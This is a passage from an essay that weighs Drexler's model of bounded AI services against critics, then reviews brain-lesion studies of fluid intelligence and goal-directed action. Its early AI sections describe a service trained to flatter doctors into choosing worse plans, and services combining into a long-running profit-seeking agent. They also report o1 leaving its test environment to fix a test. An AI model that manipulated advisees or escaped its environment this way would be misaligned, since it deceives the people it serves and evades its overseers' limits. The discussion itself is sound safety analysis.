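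He describes how AI services could design a complex product, and the same steps would suit a drug. Suppose a group of hospitals wants a pill that slows the growth of a certain tumour. A conversational service asks the doctors what they need and which side effects their patients would accept. Another service turns their answers into a specification, for example that the molecule must block one protein and not damage the liver. A third service proposes molecules, a fourth predicts how each would behave in the body, and a fifth scores the predictions against the specification. The last three steps repeat until the services have found, say, twenty good candidates or used up their computing budget. Other services, trained to find faults, then look for dangers in the candidates.

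The design process stops there. The doctors pick a candidate or reject them all, and regulators decide whether anyone may test it on patients. A trial would be a new task with its own services and approvals. If no existing service can predict liver damage for this type of molecule, a development service builds one and finishes when the new service passes its tests. People set the goal and decide what to do with the results, and none of the services has curing cancer as its own goal.

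The services could still manipulate the doctors if developers rewarded them for the wrong thing. Suppose an advisory service can either honestly describe a plan worth 10, which the doctors have a 50% chance of choosing, or describe a plan worth 8 in flattering terms, which they have a 90% chance of choosing. If developers reward the service for results, the honest description earns 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average and the flattering one earns 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so training will encourage flattery. Drexler would instead reward the service for how good each plan would be *if the doctors adopted it*. The first plan would then score 10 and the second 8, however the service described them. This removes one reason to manipulate people, but Drexler admits that companies competing for customers may still sell whatever advice is most appealing.

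### How services differ from modules

Drexler is describing how people organise technology, whereas massive modularity is a theory of how evolution built the mind, though his services may sound like its modules. A service can also be much more capable than a module. It could exceed any human's knowledge of chemistry or draw up a company's strategy. Some services, such as self-driving cars, are themselves agents. Drexler defines a service by what it does for its client and leaves open what is inside it.

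Drexler's main claim is that AI could do every kind of task without any single system having lasting goals. This could be true even if each service had a domain-general core. He also predicts that broadly capable systems will be made up of narrower ones, because specialists are easier to train and test. This prediction is much closer to massive modularity, and it could be false without undermining his main claim.

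### Whether agents would win anyway

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that AIs that only give people information will lose out to AIs that act, partly because waiting for people is slow. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. A trading system that spends half its time waiting for a human can therefore become at most twice as fast. The human share of the time also grows as AI improves. If a job takes ten hours of computing and one hour of human review, the review takes about 9% of the time. If the computing time falls to six minutes, the review takes more than 90%.

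People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as simple as clicking on the wrong square. Customers also tend to want results more than advice; for example, someone who asks for directions would usually rather be at their destination already.

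Gwern's other reason is that acting makes an AI more intelligent. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest effective dose of a drug, to the nearest milligram, between 0 and 1,000 milligrams. It may need about a thousand tests if it has to choose every dose in advance, but only about ten if it can choose each dose after seeing the previous result, because each test can then halve the remaining range. Similarly, AlphaGo first learned from records of human games, but became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that people had never reached.

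These are good arguments against AI that can only answer questions, but Drexler's services can do more. A dose-finding service could choose its own experiments and still stop when it found the dose. The intelligence argument therefore shows that freedom to act is useful within a task, but it provides little evidence about whether a system needs goals that outlast the task.

The argument about speed is harder to answer. Drexler accepts that people will hand over quick decisions, such as steering a missile, but expects them to keep control of strategy, where an hour's delay matters less. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer people several excellent options. This is plausible when the choice is between three ten-year plans, but much less so for the thousands of smaller choices needed to carry out each plan. Someone who makes only the first choice may have little influence over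 what follows.

Companies have in any case chosen to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to user demand and business sense. It also describes how OpenAI's o1 model left its test environment to fix a broken test. The task was bounded, but the model used means its developers hadn't expected. Limiting when a task ends is evidently not enough, and developers also need to limit how a system may complete it.

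### Whether one system would generalise better

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) agreed with Drexler that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do everything. But he argued that making each service more powerful, which would help a combination of them compete with a unified agent, would also make it harder to ensure that each one is safe.

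Ngo doubts that every task divides neatly. While writing his response, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it, and draw on a wide range of other knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He accepts that an AI might have modules, but thinks training would find better ways to divide the work than people could design or even understand. If a service didn't have to perform a task that people could identify, each lobe of the brain would count as one, and a collection of services could be as dangerous as any other mind.

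People also use most of the same faculties for most tasks. If many services needed the same faculties, it would be more efficient to build them once, in a system that could pick up new tasks quickly. Ngo thinks such a system would be the kind of general AI that safety researchers worry about, rather than a service.

Drexler had argued that the task of training one system to do everything would be hard even to define. A single system that learned both to drive and to hold witty conversations would need suitable data and a suitable measure of success for each skill, and researchers at the time had trouble transferring skills even between similar video games. He also noted that distinct components can still exchange detailed information. Language models have since shown that Ngo was largely right about the efficiency of sharing faculties. But a system that shares faculties across tasks need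 not have lasting goals because, as Ruthenis accepts, it can take a new objective for each task.

### Whether services could add up to an agent

A combination of services might have a lasting goal even if no individual service does. For example, a planner might work for an hour and produce a plan, and an executor might carry out the next step of whatever plan it receives. Both finish quickly, but if a scaffold keeps the objective "maximise shareholder value" and runs the two in a loop, the combination could pursue profit for years.

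Ngo thinks competition could produce something like this without anyone intending it. Once a chief executive could no longer improve on an AI's advice, or on the way another AI carried it out, the company would have little reason to keep the chief executive. He also expects unfamiliar tasks to require an overseer service that combines the others. The overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to monitor plans for a long time, which would make it hard to keep bounded. Drexler could reply that the overseer would itself consist of bounded services. In that case, Ngo says, their disagreement is about how well such a divided overseer could compete.

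*Tools want to become agents* describes a more direct way for a tool to become an agent. Someone asks an AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be unusually good at getting things done, so the best plan may be to let it act.

Drexler acknowledges these risks. He writes that there is no "bright line" between agents and other systems, expects services to interact in unwanted ways quite often, and thinks people may deliberately build systems to make as much money as possible. But he argues that a collection of services is easier to control than a single agent, because people can read the planner's output before the executor receives it, or have a competing service criticise it.

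These checks are valuable, but they take time and money, so the pressures that Gwern describes apply to them too. A planner that runs for only an hour can also produce a plan whose consequences last for decades. Even if the planner doesn't aim to preserve itself, its plan could depend on nobody interrupting the executor. Drexler's model shows that general ability doesn't require a lasting agent, but it gives much less assurance that people will avoid assembling one.

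### Drexler's second thoughts

In 2023, Drexler revisited his report in light of GPT-4 and similar models. He thought his abstract model still described AI development quite well, though language models were very different from anything he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, and developers could fit it to a particular job with some extra training or just instructions.

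He conceded that this significantly weakened his argument that a single general system would be too complicated to build, though he did not think it decisive. He also concluded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought and that people would probably build them. He still knew of no persuasive argument that they would be more valuable or safer than an equally capable organisation of AIs with limited roles.

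His conclusions about goals were mixed. Language models had learned a great deal about the world by predicting text, without acting in it, which supported his view that intelligence and lasting goals can be separated. But they could also imitate almost any character, including an AI that wants to conquer the world, and a good enough imitation may do the same harm as an AI that really has that goal. Some of his reassurance is now out of date, because developers also train models extensively to act.

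### Narrow jobs and narrow workers

Drexler's prediction that narrow systems would combine into broad ones relied partly on the example of human organisations. Nobody could run a chemical company alone, but a company can divide the work among chemists, engineers and accountants. However, these specialists all have general intelligence, even though their jobs are narrow. An accountant can notice smoke coming from a reactor, ask why an invoice looks odd, or retrain as a chemist.

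Today's teams of AI agents are usually made up of copies of one broadly capable model, each with its own instructions, tools and memory. In a team that writes software, one copy might plan the work, others write the code and another test it. If the tester fails, the developers can give its instructions to any other copy. They could not do this with a machine made up of a chess program, a face recogniser and a translator, because the chess program cannot translate.

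Working as a team has advantages. Several copies can work at once, each can concentrate on a few documents, and a copy that didn't write the code may notice mistakes the writer missed. These advantages support Drexler's claim that AIs in limited roles can carry out large projects. But they don't show that narrow modules can be combined into a general system, because each member of the team was already general. Even when a team uses a narrow program, such as one that predicts protein shapes, a general model usually decides when to use it and what to do with the result.

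To test the stacking idea, researchers would need to take models that can each do only one job, connect them with a router too simple to solve problems itself, and give the resulting system tasks unlike any in the models' training.

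## Whether damage to the shared network lowers reasoning ability

If the multiple-demand (MD) network is a domain-general core, damage to it should make people worse at new problems of every kind but largely spare simpler abilities, and equally large damage elsewhere should not have this effect. A patient who loses 20 millilitres of the network should also usually reason worse than one who loses five. If the mind consists only of specialised parts, damage in one place should tend to make people worse at spatial puzzles, and damage in another should tend to make them worse at verbal ones. A large lesion would then lower scores on most tests, but only because it destroys many parts at once.

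Researchers have tested about a thousand patients and disagree about which brain damage lowers reasoning ability. Duncan's group links the loss to MD regions on both sides of the brain. A group in London links it to the right frontal lobe, and teams who combine scores from many different tests link it mainly to the left hemisphere.

### Estimating what a patient has lost

Few patients took an intelligence test before their illness, so researchers have to estimate how well they would have done, often using the National Adult Reading Test. In this test, people read aloud words with irregular spellings, such as "debt". People usually keep this ability after brain damage, and healthy people who do well on the test also tend to reason well.

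Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, used 33 healthy volunteers to work out how age and reading ability predict scores on two reasoning tests. One test consists of puzzles with geometric figures, and the other asks people to find the odd one out among sets of letters. The estimated change in a patient's ability is

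d = (observed score − predicted score) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the prediction's errors in healthy people. If the formula predicts a score of 30, the patient scores 24 and s is 4, then d is −1.5. Woolgar and colleagues averaged the results from the two tests.

The predictions accounted for only about half of the differences between the healthy volunteers. They will therefore overestimate how able some patients were before the damage and underestimate others, making the loss of ability look larger or smaller than it was. These errors don't bias the results towards any part of the brain, but they make real effects look weaker.

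### The amount of damage to the network

*Fluid intelligence after brain damage* (Woolgar, Bor and colleagues, 2007) presented early results from 82 patients. Total lesion size predicted the loss of fluid intelligence better than any other single measure, especially in patients with right frontal damage. The amount of damage to the MD network was also a good predictor. But larger lesions usually destroy more of the network, so the researchers could not yet separate the effect of lesion size from the effect of damage to the network.

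In *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, Woolgar, Parr and colleagues (2010) reported clearer results from 80 patients. Damage to each of the frontal and parietal MD regions they examined predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, and damage outside these regions did not. They argued that earlier studies had found no clear pattern because those studies compared broad groups, such as patients with frontal damage and patients with damage further back. Both groups include people whose lesions largely miss the network.

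Lesions that seem to hit the network may also do their harm by disrupting language, because language areas lie right beside MD regions. If Carruthers is right that people combine their thoughts in inner speech, disrupting language could make them worse at reasoning. The 2018 study re-examined the same 80 patients to test this explanation.

Woolgar and colleagues made one map of the MD network and another of the language system. The MD map came from scans of 63 healthy people remembering either four or eight positions in a grid, and the language map came from scans of 220 people reading either sentences or lists of made-up words. Each point on a map shows the proportion of people whose brains responded there. If a lesion destroys 10 millilitres of tissue where 30% of people showed MD activity and 5% showed language activity, it counts as 3 millilitres of MD damage and 0.5 millilitres of language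 damage.

The more MD damage patients had, the more fluid intelligence they seemed to have lost, with a correlation of −0.30. For language damage, the correlation was close to zero. Language damage, but not MD damage, predicted worse scores on verbal fluency, a test in which patients had a minute to think of as many words as possible beginning with a given letter.

This looks like good evidence that the two systems do different jobs, but the method produced part of the result. Before analysing the fluency scores, Woolgar and colleagues removed the variation that fluid intelligence could predict, which would also have removed much of any effect of MD damage. They also excluded people with obvious aphasia, so they could not test what happens when damage severely disrupts language. Varley's patients, who could still do arithmetic despite severe aphasia, help fill this gap. A correlation of −0.30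 is also modest and accounts for about 9% of the variation between patients.

Duncan's group later found a stronger relationship in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (2022), which came close to comparing equal amounts of damage in different places. The patients had lost an average of 8.4 millilitres of the MD network and the same average amount of the default mode network, which tends to be most active when people let their minds wander. IQ was lower in patients with more MD damage (a correlation of −0.53), but not in those with more default mode damage. Damage to the rest of the brain had a weaker relationship with IQ (−0.35) that did not meet the study's standard for significance. Nine of the patients had taken part in the earlier research, and without them the correlation for MD damage was −0.39.

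The standard deviation of MD damage was 7.3 millilitres. If the patients' IQs varied about as much as the general population's, with a standard deviation of 15, these figures imply that each extra 10 millilitres of MD damage went with an IQ roughly 8 to 11 points lower. That is a substantial difference for two teaspoons of tissue, though individual patients varied widely around the average.

### The right frontal lobe

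Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, tested many more people and reached a different conclusion. They gave 12 of Raven's matrix puzzles to 165 healthy volunteers and 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain, mostly from tumours or strokes. Only the 146 patients with frontal damage did worse than the volunteers. Those with right frontal damage did worst. Of these patients, 43% scored more than 1.5 standard deviations below the healthy average, compared with 22% of those with left frontal damage.

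The frontal patients did about as well as the volunteers on the four easiest puzzles and worse on the others. Damage to a core should produce this pattern, but a mild impairment can also go undetected on easy puzzles because almost everyone solves them.

Cipolotti and colleagues also tried to avoid linking a region to low scores merely because strokes often damage it together with its neighbours. They divided the brain into thousands of small cubes and recorded how often the same lesion damaged two neighbouring cubes and how badly the patients with that damage had scored. Their statistical model kept these two kinds of information separate while grouping related cubes. In tests on simulated impairments with known causes, the model located the responsible regions more accurately than a standard method.

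In the real patients, the model identified the middle and lower parts of the right frontal lobe and strips of cortex on either side of its rear border. The right parietal lobe contributed only weakly.

Cipolotti and colleagues then used a map from Duncan's group to test the MD theory directly. Patients whose lesions included part of the network did not score significantly worse than the other patients, and the extent of MD damage did not predict their scores. The researchers concluded that their results neither supported nor ruled out the claim that the network is the seat of fluid intelligence.

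### How much the negative result shows

That caution is justified, because both tests of the MD theory were weak. Of the patients with usable scans, 153 had some MD damage and only 23 had none. With groups this size, researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about one and a half puzzles out of 12. The left frontal patients, who were clearly impaired, scored just one puzzle below the healthy volunteers. The group with MD damage also included anyone whose lesion touched the network, however slightly.

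The measure of extent is a more serious problem. Cipolotti and colleagues divided the volume of MD damage by the volume of the whole lesion. A patient with a 2-millilitre lesion entirely inside the network therefore scores 100%, while a patient with a 60-millilitre lesion half inside it scores 50%, despite having 15 times as much damage to the network. Duncan's theory predicts that the second patient will usually be worse off, so a measure that ranks the first patient's damage as more extensive cannot fairly test that prediction.

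The choice of patients may also have affected the results. Cipolotti and colleagues excluded people with neglect, a tendency to ignore one side of space that is common after damage to the right parietal lobe. This was reasonable because someone who overlooks half of a puzzle will fail it however well they reason. But the exclusion probably removed some of the patients with the most parietal damage, which would make the parietal part of the network look less important.

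Cipolotti and colleagues also raise fair objections to the earlier work. Among the 44 patients in Woolgar's sample with purely frontal damage, MD damage was not significantly related to fluid intelligence after adjusting for other damage. The weighted maps of 2018 gave a correlation of −0.26 in these patients, which was barely significant even in a test that assumed damage could only lower scores. Woolgar's evidence that the MD parts of the frontal lobe matter more than neighbouring areas is therefore weak.

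The two groups also disagree about the parietal lobe. Woolgar had only nine patients whose damage was confined to it, and among the parietal patients the correlation between the volume of MD damage and fluid intelligence was about −0.65. Cipolotti had 20 patients with parietal damage on one side, and the correlation was about −0.06. With so few patients, both estimates are highly uncertain, and a true correlation of −0.4 would be compatible with either.

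One of Cipolotti's analyses partly supports Duncan. When the researchers analysed each connected piece of the MD network separately, damage to one piece, towards the back of the right frontal lobe, predicted lower scores. Damage to the other pieces had no clear effect. The MD network and the right frontal lobe overlap, so part of the dispute is about whether reasoning depends on the whole network or mainly on one part of it.

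### Analogies and deductions

Matrix puzzles involve only one kind of reasoning, so Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025), from the same London group, tested two others in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*.

For the analogies, people saw a set of coloured numbers and chose which of two other sets followed the same abstract rule. For example, numbers that grow in size might match numbers whose colour steadily intensifies. For the deductions, people judged whether a conclusion followed from two statements. If Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Cleo, it follows that Ann is taller than Cleo. But if Ann is taller than both Beth and Cleo, no conclusion follows about which of those two is taller.

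The table shows the average scores on these tests together with those from the earlier study of matrix puzzles.

| Group | Matrix puzzles (out of 12) | Analogies (% correct) | Deductions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 8.7 | 79 | 83 |
| Left frontal damage | 7.7 | 73 | 76 |
| Right frontal damage | 6.5 | 63 | 68 |
| Left-sided damage elsewhere | 8.0 | 79 | 77 |
| Right-sided damage elsewhere | 8.1 | 76 | 81 |

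Each analogy and deduction had two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. On deductions with no definite answer, the right frontal patients scored 48%, the left frontal patients 66% and the volunteers 76%. But there were only six of these questions, and the two frontal groups did not differ significantly on the deductions as a whole.

The clearest evidence for something like a core comes from a comparison task, in which people saw the same kinds of coloured numbers but only had to choose the set that looked most similar. Patients with frontal damage got 97% of these questions right, almost as many as the volunteers, so they could see the numbers, understand the instructions and touch the right part of the screen. They had difficulty only when they needed to work out an abstract rule, though the comparison task was also much easier.

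The maps for all three tests mainly implicated the right frontal lobe, but in slightly different places. The analogies depended most on the back of the lobe's middle part, while the deductions involved a broader area further forward. For the matrix puzzles, the most important area was in the upper part of the lobe, whereas the earlier study had emphasised the middle and lower parts. So the evidence that the right frontal lobe matters is stronger than the evidence for any specific area within it.

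The two studies are not independent either, because 116 of the 181 patients who did the matrix puzzles for Mole and colleagues were also in the earlier study. Among the 65 new patients, the 14 with right frontal damage averaged 5.6 puzzles out of 12, and the ten with left frontal damage averaged 7.3. The right frontal group again did worse, but both groups are very small.

The right frontal lobe's contribution is also unclear. Cipolotti and colleagues had suggested that it helps people see how a pattern progresses, because their right frontal patients had particular trouble with puzzles of that kind. But Mole and colleagues found no significant difference between left and right frontal patients on analogies that involved a progression, only on those where people had to notice which item was the odd one out. They suggest that the right frontal lobe helps people keep several new ideas in mind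 at once. This would explain their results, but they proposed it after seeing the data.

### Evidence for the left frontal lobe

Urbanski and colleagues found the opposite pattern. In *Reasoning by analogy requires the left frontal pole*, they tested 27 patients with frontal damage on analogies and traced the ability to solve them to the front of the left hemisphere. Mole and colleagues object that the study can't rule out several other frontal areas, because too few of the patients had damage there.

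Carlo Reverberi co-wrote *What's left to explain and what's right to conclude* (2025), a commentary on Mole's study. He had earlier found that damage to the left side or the upper middle of the frontal lobes impaired deduction. Right frontal damage did not, but only eight of the patients tested had such damage. Every question also had a definite answer, whereas Mole's right frontal patients had the most difficulty with questions without one.

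The effect of brain damage also depends on the material in the test. An earlier study by Cipolotti's group used both matrix puzzles and a mainly verbal reasoning test. Compared with healthy people, only patients with right frontal damage did significantly worse on the matrices, and only those with left frontal damage did worse on the verbal test. This looks more like damage to specialised parts than the loss of a single core. Duncan could reply that the MD network has left and right halves, each with easier access to the specialised regions nearby, so damage to a shared network might still affect verbal and visual problems differently.

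The groups also disagree about whether patients with frontal damage have lost one ability or several. Duncan's group has argued that a loss of fluid intelligence explains most of these patients' difficulties with several common tests of mental control, including verbal fluency. But *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* (Chan, MacPherson and colleagues, 2018) found that, even after adjustment for fluid intelligence, frontal patients did worse than healthy people on verbal fluency and were slower to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Patients with left frontal damage had more trouble with both tasks than those with right frontal damage. *Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex* also concludes that fluid intelligence cannot fully explain poor verbal fluency.

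Mole's patients showed the same left-sided pattern on these two tasks, although right frontal damage impaired their reasoning more. The frontal lobes therefore seem to contain at least two kinds of control that can fail separately. A core for reasoning could be one of them, but it would not perform every function that psychologists attribute to mental control.

### What many tests have in common

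Some teams study the general factor, g, instead of scores on a few reasoning puzzles. In *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping*, Gläscher, Rudrauf and colleagues (2010) calculated g for 241 patients. Lower g was associated with damage to a limited set of frontal and parietal regions, including the front of the left frontal lobe, and to the nerve fibres that connect distant regions. Ralph Adolphs, one of the researchers, told Caltech that g could have depended on the whole brain rather than on particular areas, but that they had not found this.

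*An integrative architecture for general intelligence and executive function* (Barbey, Colom and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar pattern in 182 patients. Damage to frontal and parietal regions on the left, and to the fibres between them, lowered g. Many patients were veterans with penetrating head wounds. Such wounds can also tear nerve fibres far from the visible damage, so the lesion maps may not show all of the harm.

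The largest of these studies, *Cognition disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, 2026), combined results from up to 23 tests of language, memory, speed and the ability to judge shapes and positions for each of 473 patients. Lower g was associated with damage around where the left temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, and with damage to the white matter beneath the cortex.

Sozer and colleagues laid each patient's lesion over a map of nerve fibres in healthy people and calculated what share of the fibres between each pair of regions the lesion would have cut. The connections most closely tied to g ran between the left frontal and temporal lobes, between the left temporal and parietal lobes, and between the two hemispheres. These are estimates, since nobody measured the patients' own fibres, but they suggest that someone can lose general ability because the connections between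 regions are cut, even if the regions themselves are intact. We would expect this under Duncan's theory, since the MD network has to exchange information with specialised regions.

Sozer and colleagues also removed g from the scores for particular abilities, such as memory and language, and mapped those abilities again. The new maps overlapped less. The map for verbal memory, for example, had spread over much of the left temporal lobe and into the parietal lobe, but it shrank to an area on the inner and lower side of the temporal lobe that researchers already knew to be important for memory.

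Two patients who both did badly on tests of shape and position show why this matters. One had damage on the right side of the brain and average g, so the difficulty was specific to those tests. The other had damage on the left and low g, and had no particular problem with shapes once the researchers took g into account. Someone who looked only at the original scores might conclude that both lesions had hit a region for spatial ability.

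This is useful for mapping particular abilities, but it is weaker evidence for a core than it may seem. The statistical model that removes g also makes the remaining scores for different abilities independent. Maps based on independent scores will tend to overlap less, whatever g consists of. Sozer and colleagues checked that adjusting for age or lesion size did not have the same effect, but neither adjustment makes the scores independent.

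### Why the answers fall on different sides

Much of the conflict probably arises because the tests depend on language. Almost every test requires people to understand instructions, and many require them to speak. Difficulty understanding speech may therefore lower someone's scores on vocabulary, memory and arithmetic together. The centre of Sozer's map is close to areas that process speech, as we would expect if language difficulties explain some of the result.

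Sozer and colleagues reply that about half of their tests were mainly visual, and that removing g from the scores has a different effect from adjusting for language problems. This makes it unlikely that language problems explain the whole result, though they do not claim to have settled the matter. People may talk themselves through visual tests as well, and a small lesion in the left hemisphere can damage both a language region and the MD region beside it.

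Cipolotti and colleagues instead excluded anyone who did very badly at naming objects, so they could be more confident that the remaining patients had failed the puzzles because of poor reasoning. But language usually depends on the left hemisphere, so this rule would exclude many people with severe damage there and few with severe damage on the right. The left frontal patients who remained may have had lesions in places that did unusually little harm, even though the lesions were about as large as those of the right frontal patients.

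A broad battery also includes questions that people answer from stored knowledge, and frontal patients can often still answer these. In 1995, Duncan and two colleagues described three frontal patients who scored much lower on a test of fluid intelligence than on a standard battery, while five patients with damage elsewhere showed no such gap. A researcher using only the battery would have missed much of what the frontal patients had lost.

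A score that combines several abilities also reflects the regions each ability depends on. *Lesion mapping of cognitive abilities linked to intelligence* (2009), an earlier study of 241 patients, mapped the four parts of a standard test battery separately. Verbal comprehension, for instance, depended on the lower part of the left frontal lobe. If enough parts of a battery rely on the left hemisphere, damage there will lower the combined score even if no single region serves them all.

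### What remains of the case for a core

These studies at least agree that reasoning does not depend simply on how much brain a person has left. In the London patients, lesion size was unrelated to scores for analogies, deductions or matrix puzzles, and in Duncan's 2022 study total damage did not significantly predict IQ. The large studies also all link reasoning or g to some part of the frontal lobes or to the fibres leading to them. People can lose much of their language ability and still reason well, or lose reasoning ability while their language remains good.

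None of the studies establishes that the whole MD network is necessary. The evidence is fairly good for its frontal part, especially on the right, but the evidence for its parietal part comes from a few patients and is conflicting. A good next step would be to measure the volume of MD damage in all of Cipolotti's patients, whose lesions the researchers have already traced. If that volume predicted the patients' scores and the same amount of damage next to the network did not, the result would support Duncan's theory much more strongly than the existing studies do.

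None of these studies shows general ability failing completely. The right frontal patients still solved more than half of the matrix puzzles. But everyone in the London studies had damage on only one side, and the MD network has regions on both. If the undamaged side can partly compensate, we should expect a partial loss even if the network is essential. Slow-growing tumours, which most of the frontal patients had, may also give the brain time to adapt. A partial loss is therefore compatible with a core, but also with a network that makes reasoning easier without being essential to it.

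The network also seems to help with tasks other than reasoning. MacGregor, Gilbert and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Contributions of the Domain-General (Multiple Demand) and the Language-Selective Brain Networks*, studied 19 people with long-standing brain damage. Those with more MD damage needed a clearer recording to make out half the words in distorted speech. But MD damage did not affect how well people understood clear sentences that contained ambiguous words, such as "bank". The sample was small, and nearly everyone did well on the ambiguous sentences, which may have hidden a mild impairment. Still, the results fit better with a network that helps with some demanding tasks of many kinds than with one devoted to abstract puzzles.

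In Duncan's 2022 study, MD damage was associated with lower IQ but had no significant relationship with scores on tasks designed to resemble everyday activities, which patients also found difficult.

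## Whether people can keep their intelligence and lose purposeful action

Some people do well on intelligence tests after brain damage but can no longer manage their own lives. Their cases bear on Ruthenis's claim that goal-directedness is part of general reasoning and can't be removed without losing the rest. If an injury can remove goal-directedness and leave the rest intact, the claim is either false of people or true only in a narrower sense.

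Purposeful action can fail in several ways. Someone who means to visit a sick friend has to care enough to prefer the visit to an evening at home, keep it in mind through a busy day, fit it in with work and shopping, and get out of the chair. Brain damage can impair the ability to value outcomes, keep a goal active, organise several goals or start an action, and a patient may lose one of these abilities and keep the others.

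### A man who chose badly

A patient known as EVR was 35 when surgery to remove a brain tumour left him with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* describes him before the operation as a happily married father of two and a leader in his community. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, recount that he then lost his job because he was unreliable and disorganised, and went bankrupt after an unwise business venture. His marriage ended, a new relationship soon failed, and he moved in with his parents. Yet when Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio reported his case in 1985, he did as well as healthy people, or better, on almost every standard test of language, intelligence, attention and mental control.

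EVR still pursued things, since he started a business and a relationship, but he seems to have lost the ability to judge which outcomes were worth pursuing. Later experiments on other people with ventromedial damage, which Schneider and Koenigs review, support this reading. In one, patients kept choosing a food after they had eaten their fill of it. In another, patients who preferred X to Y and Y to Z were less likely than healthy people to choose X over Z. Similar patients were also more likely to choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later. People with such unstable preferences would find it hard to keep acting toward the same outcome, as coherent agency requires.

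In the best-known of these experiments, the Iowa Gambling Task, people draw cards from four decks to win or lose money. Two decks pay more at first but lose money in the long run. Healthy people learn to avoid these decks and begin to sweat slightly before drawing from them. Patients with ventromedial damage keep drawing from them and do not sweat beforehand. Damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes can also lower scores, perhaps because the task needs other kinds of mental control. But a study of 344 patients linked low scores most strongly to ventromedial damage.

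EVR's high test scores are weaker evidence that he kept his general intelligence than they seem. Duncan, Burgess and Emslie found in *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (1995) that patients with frontal lobe damage and superior IQs on the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale can show impairments of 20 to 60 points on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems. Researchers need a score on this kind of test to show that a patient has kept general intelligence.

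### A list of errands

Standard tests also don't measure much of what people do with their intelligence. According to *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test*, they rarely require people to organise their own behaviour for more than a few minutes. In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, Shallice and Burgess (1991) devised two tests that do.

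In the errands test, patients receive a list of simple jobs to do in a street of shops and some arbitrary rules to follow. The jobs include buying particular items, writing down certain information and getting to a certain place (*Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control*). A later version for hospitals includes collecting an envelope from a secretary and buying a postcard and a bottle of water (*Neuropsychology, social cognition and global functioning among bipolar, schizophrenic patients*). An examiner notes every broken rule and forgotten errand, but the patient has to decide what to do next. In the other test, patients divide 15 minutes between six tasks at a desk, also under rules about order and timing.

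Shallice and Burgess gave these tests to three patients with head injuries that involved the prefrontal cortex. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on various other tests of frontal function. But all three had severe difficulty with the new tests. They worked inefficiently, broke rules and typically spent too long on a single task.

Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They concluded that the patients could not reactivate an earlier intention after a delay unless something around them signalled it. For example, a patient who plans to buy bread and then post a letter might remember the letter if there is a postbox outside the bakery, but otherwise carry it home. Such a patient has goals and can explain them, but has trouble returning to a goal without a reminder, which a day with several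 goals constantly requires.

Duncan's objection applies here too, because the intelligence test was a Wechsler test. *Prospective Memory Impairment and Executive Dysfunction in Prefrontal Lobe Damaged Patients* partly addresses it. Two patients with impaired memory for delayed intentions scored 35 and 34 on a version of Raven's matrices, almost exactly the averages of the healthy people they were compared with. However, this version has only 36 puzzles, and most healthy adults solve nearly all of them, so it could easily miss a moderate loss of intelligence.

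### Knowing the rule and not following it

In goal neglect, people can state a rule but fail to act on it. This at first looks like more evidence that intelligence and purposeful action are separate. *Binet's Error* describes the task that Duncan developed to measure goal neglect. Pairs of letters and digits flash in quick succession, and people have to report the letters on one side, ignore the digits, and change sides when they see a certain cue. The experimenters check that everyone understands and remembers the instructions, but people still often fail to follow them. Someone might see the cue, keep reading from the old side, and afterwards explain correctly what the cue meant.

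In 1996, however, Duncan and his colleagues reported that goal neglect is common in frontal patients and in healthy people with low fluid intelligence, but rare in people with above-average scores. People who are better at solving new problems therefore also seem to be better at keeping to a rule. Duncan's theory of mental programs explains this link. A person who builds a poor program for a task may leave out one of the task's rules, just as a person who divides a matrix puzzle badly may overlook one of the puzzle's features.

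A correlation alone can't show that the two abilities share a mechanism, but Tschentscher's experiment also suggests that they do. In it, less intelligent volunteers missed more targets after memorising extra rules they did not need. Goal neglect is therefore the best evidence in this area for Ruthenis's view. However, it concerns goals that someone else has set and that last for seconds or minutes, so it is weaker evidence about the kind of purpose that EVR lost.

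### What fluid intelligence explains

A patient who fails a test of planning may have lost a specific ability to plan, or may have become worse at difficult tasks in general. To distinguish these possibilities, Roca, Parr and colleagues (2010) asked in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* whether patients do worse than healthy people with the same fluid intelligence.

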